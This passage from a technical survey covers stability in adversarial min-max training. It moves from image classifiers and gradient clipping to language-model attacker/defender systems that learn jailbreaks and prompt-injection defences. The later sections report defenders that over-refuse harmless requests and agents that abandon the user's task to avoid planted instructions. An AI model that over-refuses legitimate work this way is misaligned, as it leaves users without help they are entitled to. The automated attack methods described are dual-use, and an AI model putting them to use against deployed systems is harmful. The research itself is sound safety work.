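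### Whether the two sides should share a loss

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the fault to the loss itself. The attacker and defender both care about the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Gradient methods can't use the error because it jumps between these values, so practitioners replace it with the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. The defender limits the error by lowering this bound, but the attacker may raise it and still leave the error at zero.

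Their example has one perturbation that spreads the probability almost evenly over all the classes and another that concentrates it on two. With ten classes, suppose the first gives the correct class 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The predicted label is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so the predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example produced by the second.

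Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class $j$, it maximises the margin by which the score of $j$ exceeds the score of the correct class $y$:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big)$$

If the largest margin is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the resulting perturbation. The two levels of the problem have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* presents the shared loss as a second gap in the theory of PGD training, after the false corollary of Danskin's theorem. The argument is also a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

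The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one search per wrong class, so each CIFAR-10 image needs nine searches instead of one. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with it at a budget of 8/255. APGD in the table is a PGD variant from AutoAttack, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean, last | 40-step PGD, best checkpoint | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best checkpoint | APGD, last |
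|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| Ten-step TRADES | 81.42 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| Ten-step BETA | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| 20-step BETA | 81.72 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA training showed almost no robust overfitting. But at the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD were about equally robust, so early stopping gives most of the same benefit with an attack that needs less computation. BETA's advantage at the last checkpoint also shrinks from 5.6 points under PGD to 1.5 under APGD. Oddly, the last PGD-trained network did better under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. This is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points.

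When used to test trained classifiers, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models. It used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. This supports the claim that the margin is a good objective for an attacker. But the targeted version of APGD, already part of AutoAttack, came equally close with the same 30 steps, so evaluators had already found much of this gain without giving up the zero-sum view of training.

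*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains robust overfitting without changing the loss of the standard min-max game. It attributes the problem to an imbalance between the players, in which the defender memorises non-robust features that don't carry over to new images after the learning rate drops. It likens this to the false fitting of non-robust features in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, but objects that such theory covers only toy models and static players. The theory of substitute losses is also unsettled. Robey and colleagues cite two papers claiming that no convex substitute is reliable for robust linear classifiers, and a third that disputes this.

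Giving the attacker and defender separate objectives would not stop the feature reversal. With only two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does, so an attacker that maximises either one chooses the same perturbation. In the small example, the attacker would still turn $0.5y$ into $-0.5y$ and then into $1.5y$, and a defender that retrained fully on each version would reverse its weight every time.

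## Gradient clipping and other limits on the size of a step

Gradient clipping limits how far a single update can move the parameters, whereas the remedies so far change the direction of an update, the order of play or the loss. It takes very little computation, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as almost standard in the training of large language models. In a min-max game, clipping can keep a run from blowing up, but it doesn't make the two players converge if they are circling each other.

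### Clipping by norm and by value

Clipping by norm shortens a gradient $g$ whose length exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\Big)$$

With $c=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$, which has norm 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. Clipping by value treats each component separately:

$$g_i \leftarrow \max(-c,\min(c,g_i))$$

Clipping by value at 1 turns $(3,4)$ into $(1,1)$, which points in a different direction. If every component exceeds the threshold in magnitude, clipping keeps only their signs, as in FGSM. Value thresholds are also not comparable to norm thresholds. In a network with a million parameters, clipping by value at 0.01 still allows a gradient norm of up to 10.

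Gradient clipping comes from work on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a sequence. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) reduces such a network to $x_t = w^t x_0$, whose derivative with respect to $w$ is $t\,w^{t-1}x_0$. With $x_0=1$, the derivative after 50 positions is about 0.29 for $w=0.9$, 50 for $w=1$ and 5,300 for $w=1.1$. The curvature explodes along with the gradient, so the loss surface has a steep wall. An ordinary step taken at the wall can move the parameters far away, while clipping the step keeps them nearby.

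Mikolov had already clipped the contributions of individual positions to the gradient by value. Pascanu and colleagues instead clipped the norm of the whole gradient, so that each step still pointed downhill for the current batch. They found that the two methods behaved similarly. When they trained a network to predict the next character of a text, clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character and the training error from 1.46 to 1.34. They concluded from the lower training error that clipping solves an optimisation problem rather than preventing overfitting.

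### The product game with clipped steps

In the product game $f=xy$, the joint gradient $(y,x)$ has norm $r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, which is also the distance from the saddle point. Suppose both sides update simultaneously and training clips the joint gradient at 1. Whenever $r>1$, the updates are

$$x'=x-\eta\,\frac{y}{r},\qquad y'=y+\eta\,\frac{x}{r}$$

The cross terms cancel as they do without clipping, so the squared distance becomes

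$$x'^2+y'^2=r^2+\eta^2\,\frac{x^2+y^2}{r^2}=r^2+\eta^2$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting radius of 1, clipping limits the growth of the squared radius to 0.01 per round. After 1,000 rounds the radius is about 3.3, compared with 145 without clipping. The clipped pair would need about 2.1 million rounds to reach 145. The radius still grows without limit because every step is still tangential. Clipping has no effect inside the circle $r=1$, where the pair spirals outward as before.

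Clipping each side separately doesn't help either. Define a function $h_c$ that equals $t^2/2$ for $|t|\le c$ and $c|t|-c^2/2$ beyond that, so that its derivative is $t$ clipped at $c$. With threshold $a$ for the attacker's gradient $x$ and $b$ for the defender's gradient $y$, consider

$$H=h_a(x)+h_b(y)$$

A simultaneous round leaves $H$ unchanged to first order, and because $H$ is convex, this means that $H$ can't decrease. $H$ is zero only at the saddle point, so the pair never converges to that point, whatever the thresholds are.

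Clipping also slows methods that do converge. If extragradient clips both of its gradients at 1, the squared radius falls by about 0.01 per round while $r>1$. Reducing the radius from 3.3 to 1 then takes about 1,000 rounds, compared with about 240 without clipping.

### Rare huge gradients

The product game also shows why clipping can still be useful. Suppose one bad batch gives the defender a gradient of 1,000, so that a step of size 0.1 moves it by 100. In ordinary minimisation of $x^2/2$, later steps would bring it back to within 1 of the minimum in about 44 rounds. In the product game, alternating updates would keep the pair circling at a radius of about 100 forever, because they don't pull it towards the centre. Clipping the gradient at 1 would limit the defender's move on the bad batch to 0.1.

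Gradient noise is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022) looked for such noise in GANs. They froze the networks at their initial weights, computed gradients on 1,000 batches and counted how often the size of the noise was far above its upper quartile. All their tests showed at least mildly heavy tails, and some showed extremely heavy ones.

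A Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, trained on CIFAR-10, reached a best FID of 67.37 with plain descent-ascent and 19.65 with clipping. For StyleGAN2 on small face photographs, every unclipped run produced only noise, with an FID of around 320. The best run with clipping by value reached 72.68, and its images clearly resembled faces, though they were still worse than those of a StyleGAN2 trained with Adam. These differences between clipped and unclipped training are large, but the clipped methods had an extra setting to tune.

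### What the theorems guarantee

Clipping introduces a bias. Suppose that at the solution, one batch in ten has a gradient of 9 and the others have a gradient of $-1$. The average is zero, but clipping at 1 changes it to $-0.8$, so training drifts away from the solution. In adversarial training, the rare large gradients may come from the batches on which the attack worked best. If so, a low threshold would make the defender learn less from those batches.

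The 2022 theorems of Gorbunov and colleagues control this bias by tying the threshold to the distance still to travel. Let $R$ bound the starting distance from the solution, $K$ be the number of rounds and $\beta$ the permitted probability of failure. For their basic result, the threshold is proportional to

$$\frac{R}{\eta A},\qquad A=\ln\frac{6(K+1)}{\beta}$$

For 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, $A$ is about 15.6, so a clipped step covers at most about a sixteenth of $R$, up to a constant factor. With probability at least $1-\beta$, clipped extragradient then brings a version of the duality gap below $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of gradient computations is

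$$\max\left\{\frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{\sigma^2R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

The theorem assumes that the noise has a finite variance $\sigma^2$, that the gradients change at a rate of at most $L$, and that the game is monotone, a condition that every convex-concave loss satisfies. These assumptions need to hold only in a region around the solution. Because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm, a much smaller chance of failure requires little extra computation.

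Clipped descent-ascent without the extra gradient needs a stronger condition. Write $z=(x,y)$ for the parameters, $z^*$ for the solution and $F=(\nabla_x f,-\nabla_y f)$. For some constant $\ell$, the game must satisfy

$$\|F(z)\|^2\le \ell\,\langle F(z),\,z-z^*\rangle$$

The right-hand side measures how strongly the update $-F$ points towards the solution. In the product game it is always zero, so no $\ell$ satisfies the condition. If the loss also curves the right way for each side with strength 0.1, the condition holds with $\ell=10.1$. The theorems therefore agree with the derivation above that clipping protects an already convergent method from extreme noise but doesn't supply the missing damping.

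*High-Probability Convergence for Composite and Distributed Stochastic Minimization and Variational Inequalities* (Gorbunov, Sadiev and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to noise with infinite variance. It also shows that clipping can keep training from reaching the solution, even without noise, if part of the loss is handled separately from the clipped gradient. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(x-4)^2+\tfrac12x^2$ has its minimum at 2. If training clips the gradient of the first term at 1 but applies the second in full, it settles at 1. Optimisers that apply weight decay separately from the clipped gradient have this structure. The paper's methods instead clip the difference between the gradient and a running estimate of it. This difference shrinks near the solution, so the threshold can shrink too.

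Researchers had generally believed that clipping or something similar was necessary when the variance is infinite, since a single step from the solution can then make the expected squared gradient infinite. Zhu, Xu and Ji (2026), in *The Role of Gradient Modification in Heavy-Tailed Nonconvex Stochastic Min-Max Optimization*, measured progress with a lower power of the gradient and proved that plain simultaneous descent-ascent does converge. Their assumptions allow a non-convex loss for the defender but require the attacker's side to be concave. Let $p$, between 1 and 2, be a power for which the noise has a finite average. If the attacker's side is strongly concave, the numbers of gradient computations grow like

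$$\text{plain: } \varepsilon^{-\frac{2p}{p-1}},\qquad \text{best clipped methods: } \varepsilon^{-\frac{3p-2}{p-1}}$$

For $p=1.5$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many computations without clipping and 32 times as many with it. The two rates are equal for $p=2$, where the variance is finite, and for every $p$ if the objective is concave but not strongly concave in the attacker's variables. In this concave case, clipping only strengthens the guarantee, so that it holds with high probability rather than on average.

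Zhu and colleagues also obtain the faster rate without clipping, by using steps of a fixed length. *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2025) likewise says that a clipping threshold is hard to tune and discusses normalisation, which divides every gradient by its norm, as an alternative. On the product game, each normalised simultaneous step adds $\eta^2$ to the squared distance from the saddle point, however small that distance is.

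### Clipping in the training of robust classifiers

The clip operation in the PGD code limits the perturbation, not the gradient. Clipping the attacker's gradient by norm would have no effect, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. In standard adversarial training, norm clipping can therefore affect only the defender's updates.

Gradient clipping might help against catastrophic overfitting, which two papers link to large gradient norms. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked a fixed batch of 256 images and found that robust accuracy collapsed just as the average gradient norm jumped. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained on subsets of images sorted by gradient norm. With large attack steps, training collapsed on the subsets with the largest norms but not on those with the smallest, so the paper proposed an attack that adapts its step size.

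In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation. When a component of the input gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip the component's sign. The FGSM perturbation then changes abruptly, which can cause a large weight update. They observed unusually large weight changes in the epoch of the collapse. Their main remedy is to set the smallest components of the input gradient to zero before taking the sign.

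Comparisons of adversarial training with and without clipping appear rare. The closest is a small test by Golgooni and colleagues, who clipped the defender's gradients during one-step training on CIFAR-10. They used three random seeds and an attack with a budget of 8 and a step of 16. The table adds their results for other methods trained for the same 30 epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
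|---|---|---|
| Attack step 16, clipping at 0.02 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| Attack step 16, clipping at 0.06 | 69.0 | 45.5 |
| Attack step 16, clipping at 0.10 | 78.2 | 31.1 |
| Attack step 10 | 84.3 | 45.1 |
| ZeroGrad, attack step 16 | 81.6 | 47.6 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the best seed reached 48.5% robust accuracy, but the standard deviation was 22 points. These figures are consistent with one run that collapsed to about zero and two that ended near 45% and 48.5%. The test did not include an unclipped run with a step of 16, but Wong and colleagues found that steps above 11 led to 0% robust accuracy in their own setup, so the lower thresholds probably did prevent a collapse. The lower thresholds also interfered with learning. Clipping at 0.06 gave about the same robust accuracy as shortening the attack step to 10, but clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

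### Thresholds, relative speed and Adam

Under plain gradient descent, clipping that takes effect at every step acts like a lower learning rate. For example, the defender that flips between two values on either side of zero does so because its gradient is always 1 or $-1$. Clipping that gradient at 0.1 makes the jitter ten times smaller, as would dividing the learning rate by ten.

The threshold has to lie above the usual gradient norm if clipping is to limit only the spikes. Pascanu and colleagues suggested using the average norm over many updates as a guide, and found that their results did not depend much on the exact threshold. In their 2022 GAN experiments, Gorbunov and colleagues searched over thresholds and learning rates together, with thresholds from 0.1 to 10 for clipping the norm and mostly from 0.001 to 0.1 for clipping individual gradient values. The threshold in their theorem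 is hard to use directly, because it depends on the unknown distance to the solution.

Clipping the two sides separately can also change their relative speed. If the defender's gradient has norm 5, the attacker's has norm 0.5 and both thresholds are 1, clipping cuts the defender's step to a fifth and leaves the attacker's unchanged. The size of this effect varies with the gradient norms. Slowing the attacker can remove most of the damping, as it did in the curved game $xy-0.25y^2$. Clipping the joint gradient scales both steps by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio.

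Adam already does some of this rescaling. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves its steps almost unchanged. A threshold that clips the gradient at every step therefore doesn't simply lower Adam's learning rate. The 2022 paper by Gorbunov and colleagues cites a view that Adam is a form of adaptive clipping with momentum, which may help explain why Adam works well for GANs.

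A gradient spike can still do harm under Adam. With the usual settings, a gradient 1,000 times its normal size makes the immediate update only about three times the normal step. But the spike stays in the running average of squared gradients, and after the momentum has faded, it shrinks that parameter's updates to about 3% of their normal size. Recovery takes several thousand steps. If this happens to one side of a min-max game, that side falls behind while the other keeps moving. Clipping the gradient before it enters Adam's averages largely prevents this.

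### Weight clipping limits the parameters

Weight clipping sounds similar but works on a different quantity. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, apply it to the discriminator's weights after every update:

$$w\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(w,-c,c),\qquad c=0.01$$

Weight clipping limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change with its input, as the loss requires. The gradient used to update the parameters can still be any size. In the product game, weight clipping confines the parameters to a box, which stops them from diverging but does not make them converge.

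Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", meaning a limit on the slope. If the clipping limit $c$ is large, the weights can take a long time to reach it. If $c$ is small, gradients can vanish in deep networks. For example, a layer with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and no weight larger than 0.01 can scale a signal by at most 0.5, so five such layers reduce a gradient to at most about 3% of its size. They kept the method because it was simple and already worked well.

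*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that discriminators with clipped weights learned extremely simple functions that missed much of the data's structure, and replaced weight clipping with a gradient penalty. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes weight clipping as computationally efficient, but repeats the criticism that it reduces what a network can represent.

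### Ratio clipping and the KL penalty

When the attacker is a language model, researchers often train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attacks, and training makes the tokens, or pieces of text, in the successful ones more likely. Two further limits apply to the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model during an update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same model at the start of the update, and $A$ the advantage, which is positive if an attack scored better than the average of its group. For each token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, ratio clipping maximises

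$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the clipping width, usually written with the same letter as the perturbation budget. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token in a successful attack had a probability of 0.10. Raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. For a token in a failed attack, the objective stops increasing once the probability falls below 0.08. Ratio clipping doesn't force the probability to stay in this range, because momentum or the gradients from other tokens can carry it further. It also has no effect on the first step of an update, when every ratio is 1.

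Since the reference point moves with each update, small changes can accumulate. If 24 updates in a row each raise a token's probability by 20%, it ends up about 80 times as likely, as long as it started low enough. The KL penalty limits this drift by comparing the model with a fixed base model $\pi_0$. A common form adds this cost to the loss for each token:

$$\beta\,(e^{\delta_t}-\delta_t-1),\qquad \delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

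Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. For small differences, the weighted penalty is about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\delta_t^2$, so it adds curvature near the base model. Unlike clipping, it can therefore damp circling, but it can also shift the point where training converges, as can any constant pull towards a fixed anchor.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) combined these limits when training an attacker model against a defender model. The attacker's updates used norm clipping at 1.0, ratio clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a KL weight of 0.005. Each update started with a fresh copy of AdamW, a version of Adam, so the learning rate rose gradually over the first four steps.

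These limits did not always keep the attacker close to its base model. In a second study with the same settings, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the average KL measure stayed below 3 in most of the first twelve updates. But it jumped to 2,562 in one update, when the largest gradient norm was 10,178, and to 390 in another, when the norm was 1,764.

The formulas suggest how this could happen. Adam's first step is nearly the same size whether or not the gradient has been clipped, and ratio clipping is inactive at that point. The KL term also becomes very large when the model gives a token much less probability than the base model does. If the model's probability is one ten-thousandth of the base model's, the term in brackets is about 9,990, so a modest share of such tokens is enough to produce an average in the thousands. The gradient of the penalty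 is just as large, so the penalty itself may have caused some of the spikes that norm clipping then reduced. A run with half the learning rate had no comparable spikes, but there was only one run per setting, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

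## Language models trained as attacker and defender, 2022 to 2026

When both sides are language models, the attacker keeps its parameters from one update to the next, as a GAN's generator does, so the two models can oscillate or one can get ahead of the other. The attacks are also text, which a gradient step can't change by a small amount. Early work on text avoided most of these difficulties by training a classifier, rather than a chatbot, to resist attacks over a few long rounds.

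### Classifiers hardened in rounds

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people as attackers. Their classifier had to reject any short-story continuation in which a character was injured, and contractors looked for injuries it would miss. The first round added 1,492 examples that contractors wrote unaided, the second added 12,514 automatic paraphrases, and the third added 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on the examples from every round so far.

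Contractors working without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The final classifier was no worse on ordinary stories, as both versions missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a test set.

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human attackers with a language model. Their system, DuoGuard, trains a classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text in several languages. A generator rewrites labelled examples, and the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong join its training set. The generator learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other, compared with a fixed reference model. The preferred text is the one that fooled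 the classifier. To keep training stable, Deng and colleagues retrain the classifier from scratch in every iteration.

They also prove that an idealised version converges to a Nash equilibrium. In that version, the generator maximises the classifier's loss minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty. If $q(\tilde x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label of text $\tilde x$, the generator's best response is

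$$p(\tilde x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\,q(\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

Take two texts that the reference model finds equally likely, with $q=0.9$ and $q=0.1$. For $\beta=1$, the generator makes the second text 9 times as likely as the first. The factor is about 3.5 billion for $\beta=0.1$ and only 1.25 for $\beta=10$. A large $\beta$ therefore prevents the sudden jumps between best responses that made the linear classifier of Balcan and colleagues keep reversing its weights. The theorem assumes that both sides are probability distributions that can take any shape and respond only to the latest opponent. DuoGuard instead trains network weights on an accumulating set of mistakes, so the theorem is better evidence for using the KL penalty than for expecting an actual run to converge.

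### Learning from a judge's score

An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to adjust an image's pixels by small amounts, but text consists of discrete tokens that cannot be adjusted this way. A language-model attacker therefore writes complete texts, the defender replies, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the exchange. The training gradient passes only through the attacker's own probabilities, so the attacker learns which texts worked but not how a small change to the text would affect the defender's loss.

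The perturbation budget has no exact counterpart in text either. In an image, a small enough budget guarantees that an altered 3 is still a 3, but rewriting a request can change its meaning. Some systems therefore use a judge to check whether the attacker has kept the original meaning, and penalise the attacker if it has not.

Several of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

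$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO then uses the advantage $A_i$ in the ratio-clipped objective described earlier, usually with a KL penalty. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a separate value model to estimate the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need to keep a value model's weights in memory.

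Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks, and the two that succeed earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. GRPO gives each success an advantage of $+1.73$ and each failure $-0.58$. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that prompt. This happens in 92% of groups when each attack has a 1% chance of success, but in only about 6% when the chance is 30%. A losing attacker therefore loses its gradient, much as a losing generator does in a GAN. Graded scores reduce the problem, but dividing by the standard deviation scales up very small differences as if they were large ones. If all eight attacks fail almost equally badly, GRPO may be amplifying noise in the judge's scores.

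### Who updates when

Four systems apply this kind of training to chatbots. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles and an instruction tells it which to take. The other three systems train a separate model for each role: AdvGame (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*), AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*) and MAGIC (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026, *MAGIC*). The defenders are open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

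| System | Order of updates | Attacker's main reward | Main aids to stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Both roles in one update of the shared model | The defender's reward with the sign reversed | Rewards normalised separately by role; KL penalty |
| AdvGame | Both models at every step | The defender's criteria, swapped between harmful and harmless requests | Preference pairs; text written by averaged copies of the models |
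| AdvGRPO | Ten steps on one model, then ten on the other | Success of the attack and quality of the prompt | Attacker trained first; each reward normalised separately |
| MAGIC | A block of steps on one model while the other stays frozen | The defender's reward with the sign reversed | Attacker trained first on example rewrites |

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame thus use simultaneous updates, while AdvGRPO and MAGIC alternate in blocks. In the product game, each side's gradient stays constant while the other side is frozen, so a block of $N$ steps of size $\eta$ has the same effect as one step of size $N\eta$. The orbit stays bounded only if $N\eta<2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and blocks of ten, a pair that starts at $(1,0)$ moves between radius 1 and 1.41, a much wider range than with single alternating steps, and blocks of 20 or more can make it diverge. Long blocks help when the objective of the side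 being updated has enough curvature for that side to settle near a best response, and a KL penalty can supply some of that curvature. Wen and colleagues designed MAGIC on this basis, to approximate solving one side's problem inside the other's.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the effect of block length by reducing it from ten steps to one. Over three random seeds, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, was 22.9% with single steps (standard deviation 6.6 points) and 21.8% with blocks of ten (5.4 points), so the difference means little. Bullwinkel and colleagues label the single-step version "w/o Alternating", but it still updates the two models in turn, so the test does not compare alternating with simultaneous updates.

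Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker and defender should share one model. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and Wen and colleagues say that the opposing objectives cause conflicting gradients. The role instruction lets the shared model separate the two tasks, but their gradients can still conflict. The GRPO version of AdvGame, which uses two models, had an attack success rate of 22.3% on WildJailbreak, against 41.1% for Self-RedTeam with the same base model. This comparison doesn't establish whether separate models are safer, because the attacker's reward and the judge also differed.

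### How a defender can win by refusing

If every training prompt is a harmful request, the defender can win by refusing everything. Refusal is then a best response to every attack, and the attacker cannot gain by changing its behaviour, so the pair is at a saddle point. Training could settle there with an attack success rate of zero and no oscillation, but the chatbot would be useless. Very small networks trained with PGD failed in a similar way, giving every image the same label.

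All four systems therefore mix in harmless requests. Self-RedTeam gives the defender one reward for avoiding harmful content and another for refusing exactly when it should. If each is worth 1 point, and $-1$ when the defender gets it wrong, three simple strategies score as follows:

| Defender's strategy | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average over an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
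| Answer everything | $-2$ | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If training used only harmful requests, the first and third strategies would earn the same reward. In Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests and earns a reward if the defender refuses them, so the defender also trains on requests that only look dangerous. AdvGRPO takes its harmless requests from a data set and rewards the defender for answering them helpfully.

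Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker, and it began refusing many harmless requests that resemble attacks. The share of such requests it answered in WildJailbreak fell from 99.2% before training to 49.6% after. It answered 99.6% of the requests in XSTest, another set of harmless requests that can trigger refusals, so testing over-refusal on XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

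Mixing in harmless requests does not always stop the defender from refusing too much. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 defender with GRPO, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 1.5%, but the share of the benchmark's harmless requests that the defender answered also fell, from 98.8% to 45.6%. Even their preferred version answered only 69.9%. They suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write a wide range of harmless requests that look harmful. If they are right, a weak attacker makes the defender too cautious on some inputs, as well as leaving it unsafe on others.

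Measurements of over-refusal also vary between laboratories. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input text. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered a Llama 3.1 model's rate of answering XSTest's harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%. Paulus and colleagues measured a rate of 62% for a published model that others had trained with the same method from the slightly older Llama 3.

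An agent that uses tools can avoid malicious instructions by abandoning the user's task. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to refuse instructions that an attacker has planted in the content they read, while continuing with the task. In each step, the agent earns 2.0 points for refusing such an instruction and 1.2 for advancing the user's task, but loses 2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing and carrying on earns 3.2 points, while refusing and giving up loses 0.5. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%.

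### Keeping one side from dominating

Self-RedTeam's separate normalisation of each role's rewards matters most when one role wins nearly every exchange. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns $-1$, and the attacker wins 10% of the time. Pooled across both roles, the rewards would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nine-tenths of the attacker's texts would then get an advantage of $-1$ and nine-tenths of the defender's would get $+1$, even though those results were typical for each role. With separate normalisation, the attacker's rare wins get $+3$ and its losses $-0.33$, while the defender's rare losses get $-3$ and its wins $+0.33$. Each role then learns most from the exchanges with the rarer outcome. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

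Normalisation does not help an attacker that never succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker against a fixed model first. The attacker used by Wen and colleagues often refused to write attacks at all, so they began with supervised training on examples.

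AdvGRPO also normalises each kind of reward separately before summing. Suppose that, within a group, the attacker's success score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its prompt-quality score has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a plain sum, quality would have a tenth as much influence as success. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation gives the two equal influence, unless the designer chooses other weights. Each defender prompt has only one kind of reward, for either safety or helpfulness, so this step mainly affects the attacker.

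The table shows attack success rates when Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time. Rates are in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts that people have used in practice.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
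| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| One step per turn | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Training the attacker first lowered the average on WildJailbreak by about 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. The spread between seeds was roughly three times as large when the attacker was not trained first or when normalisation was not separate, which is more suggestive than the averages. Some runs may have done well without these components while others did badly.

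### Preferences, averaged copies and the dispute over GRPO

In AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge compares the replies in pairs, and both models learn from the results. The defender is trained to give helpful answers to harmless requests and to respond to harmful ones with a safe, related reply that avoids what the user asked for. The attacker is trained to draw out the reverse, so that the defender answers harmful requests helpfully and avoids answering harmless ones.

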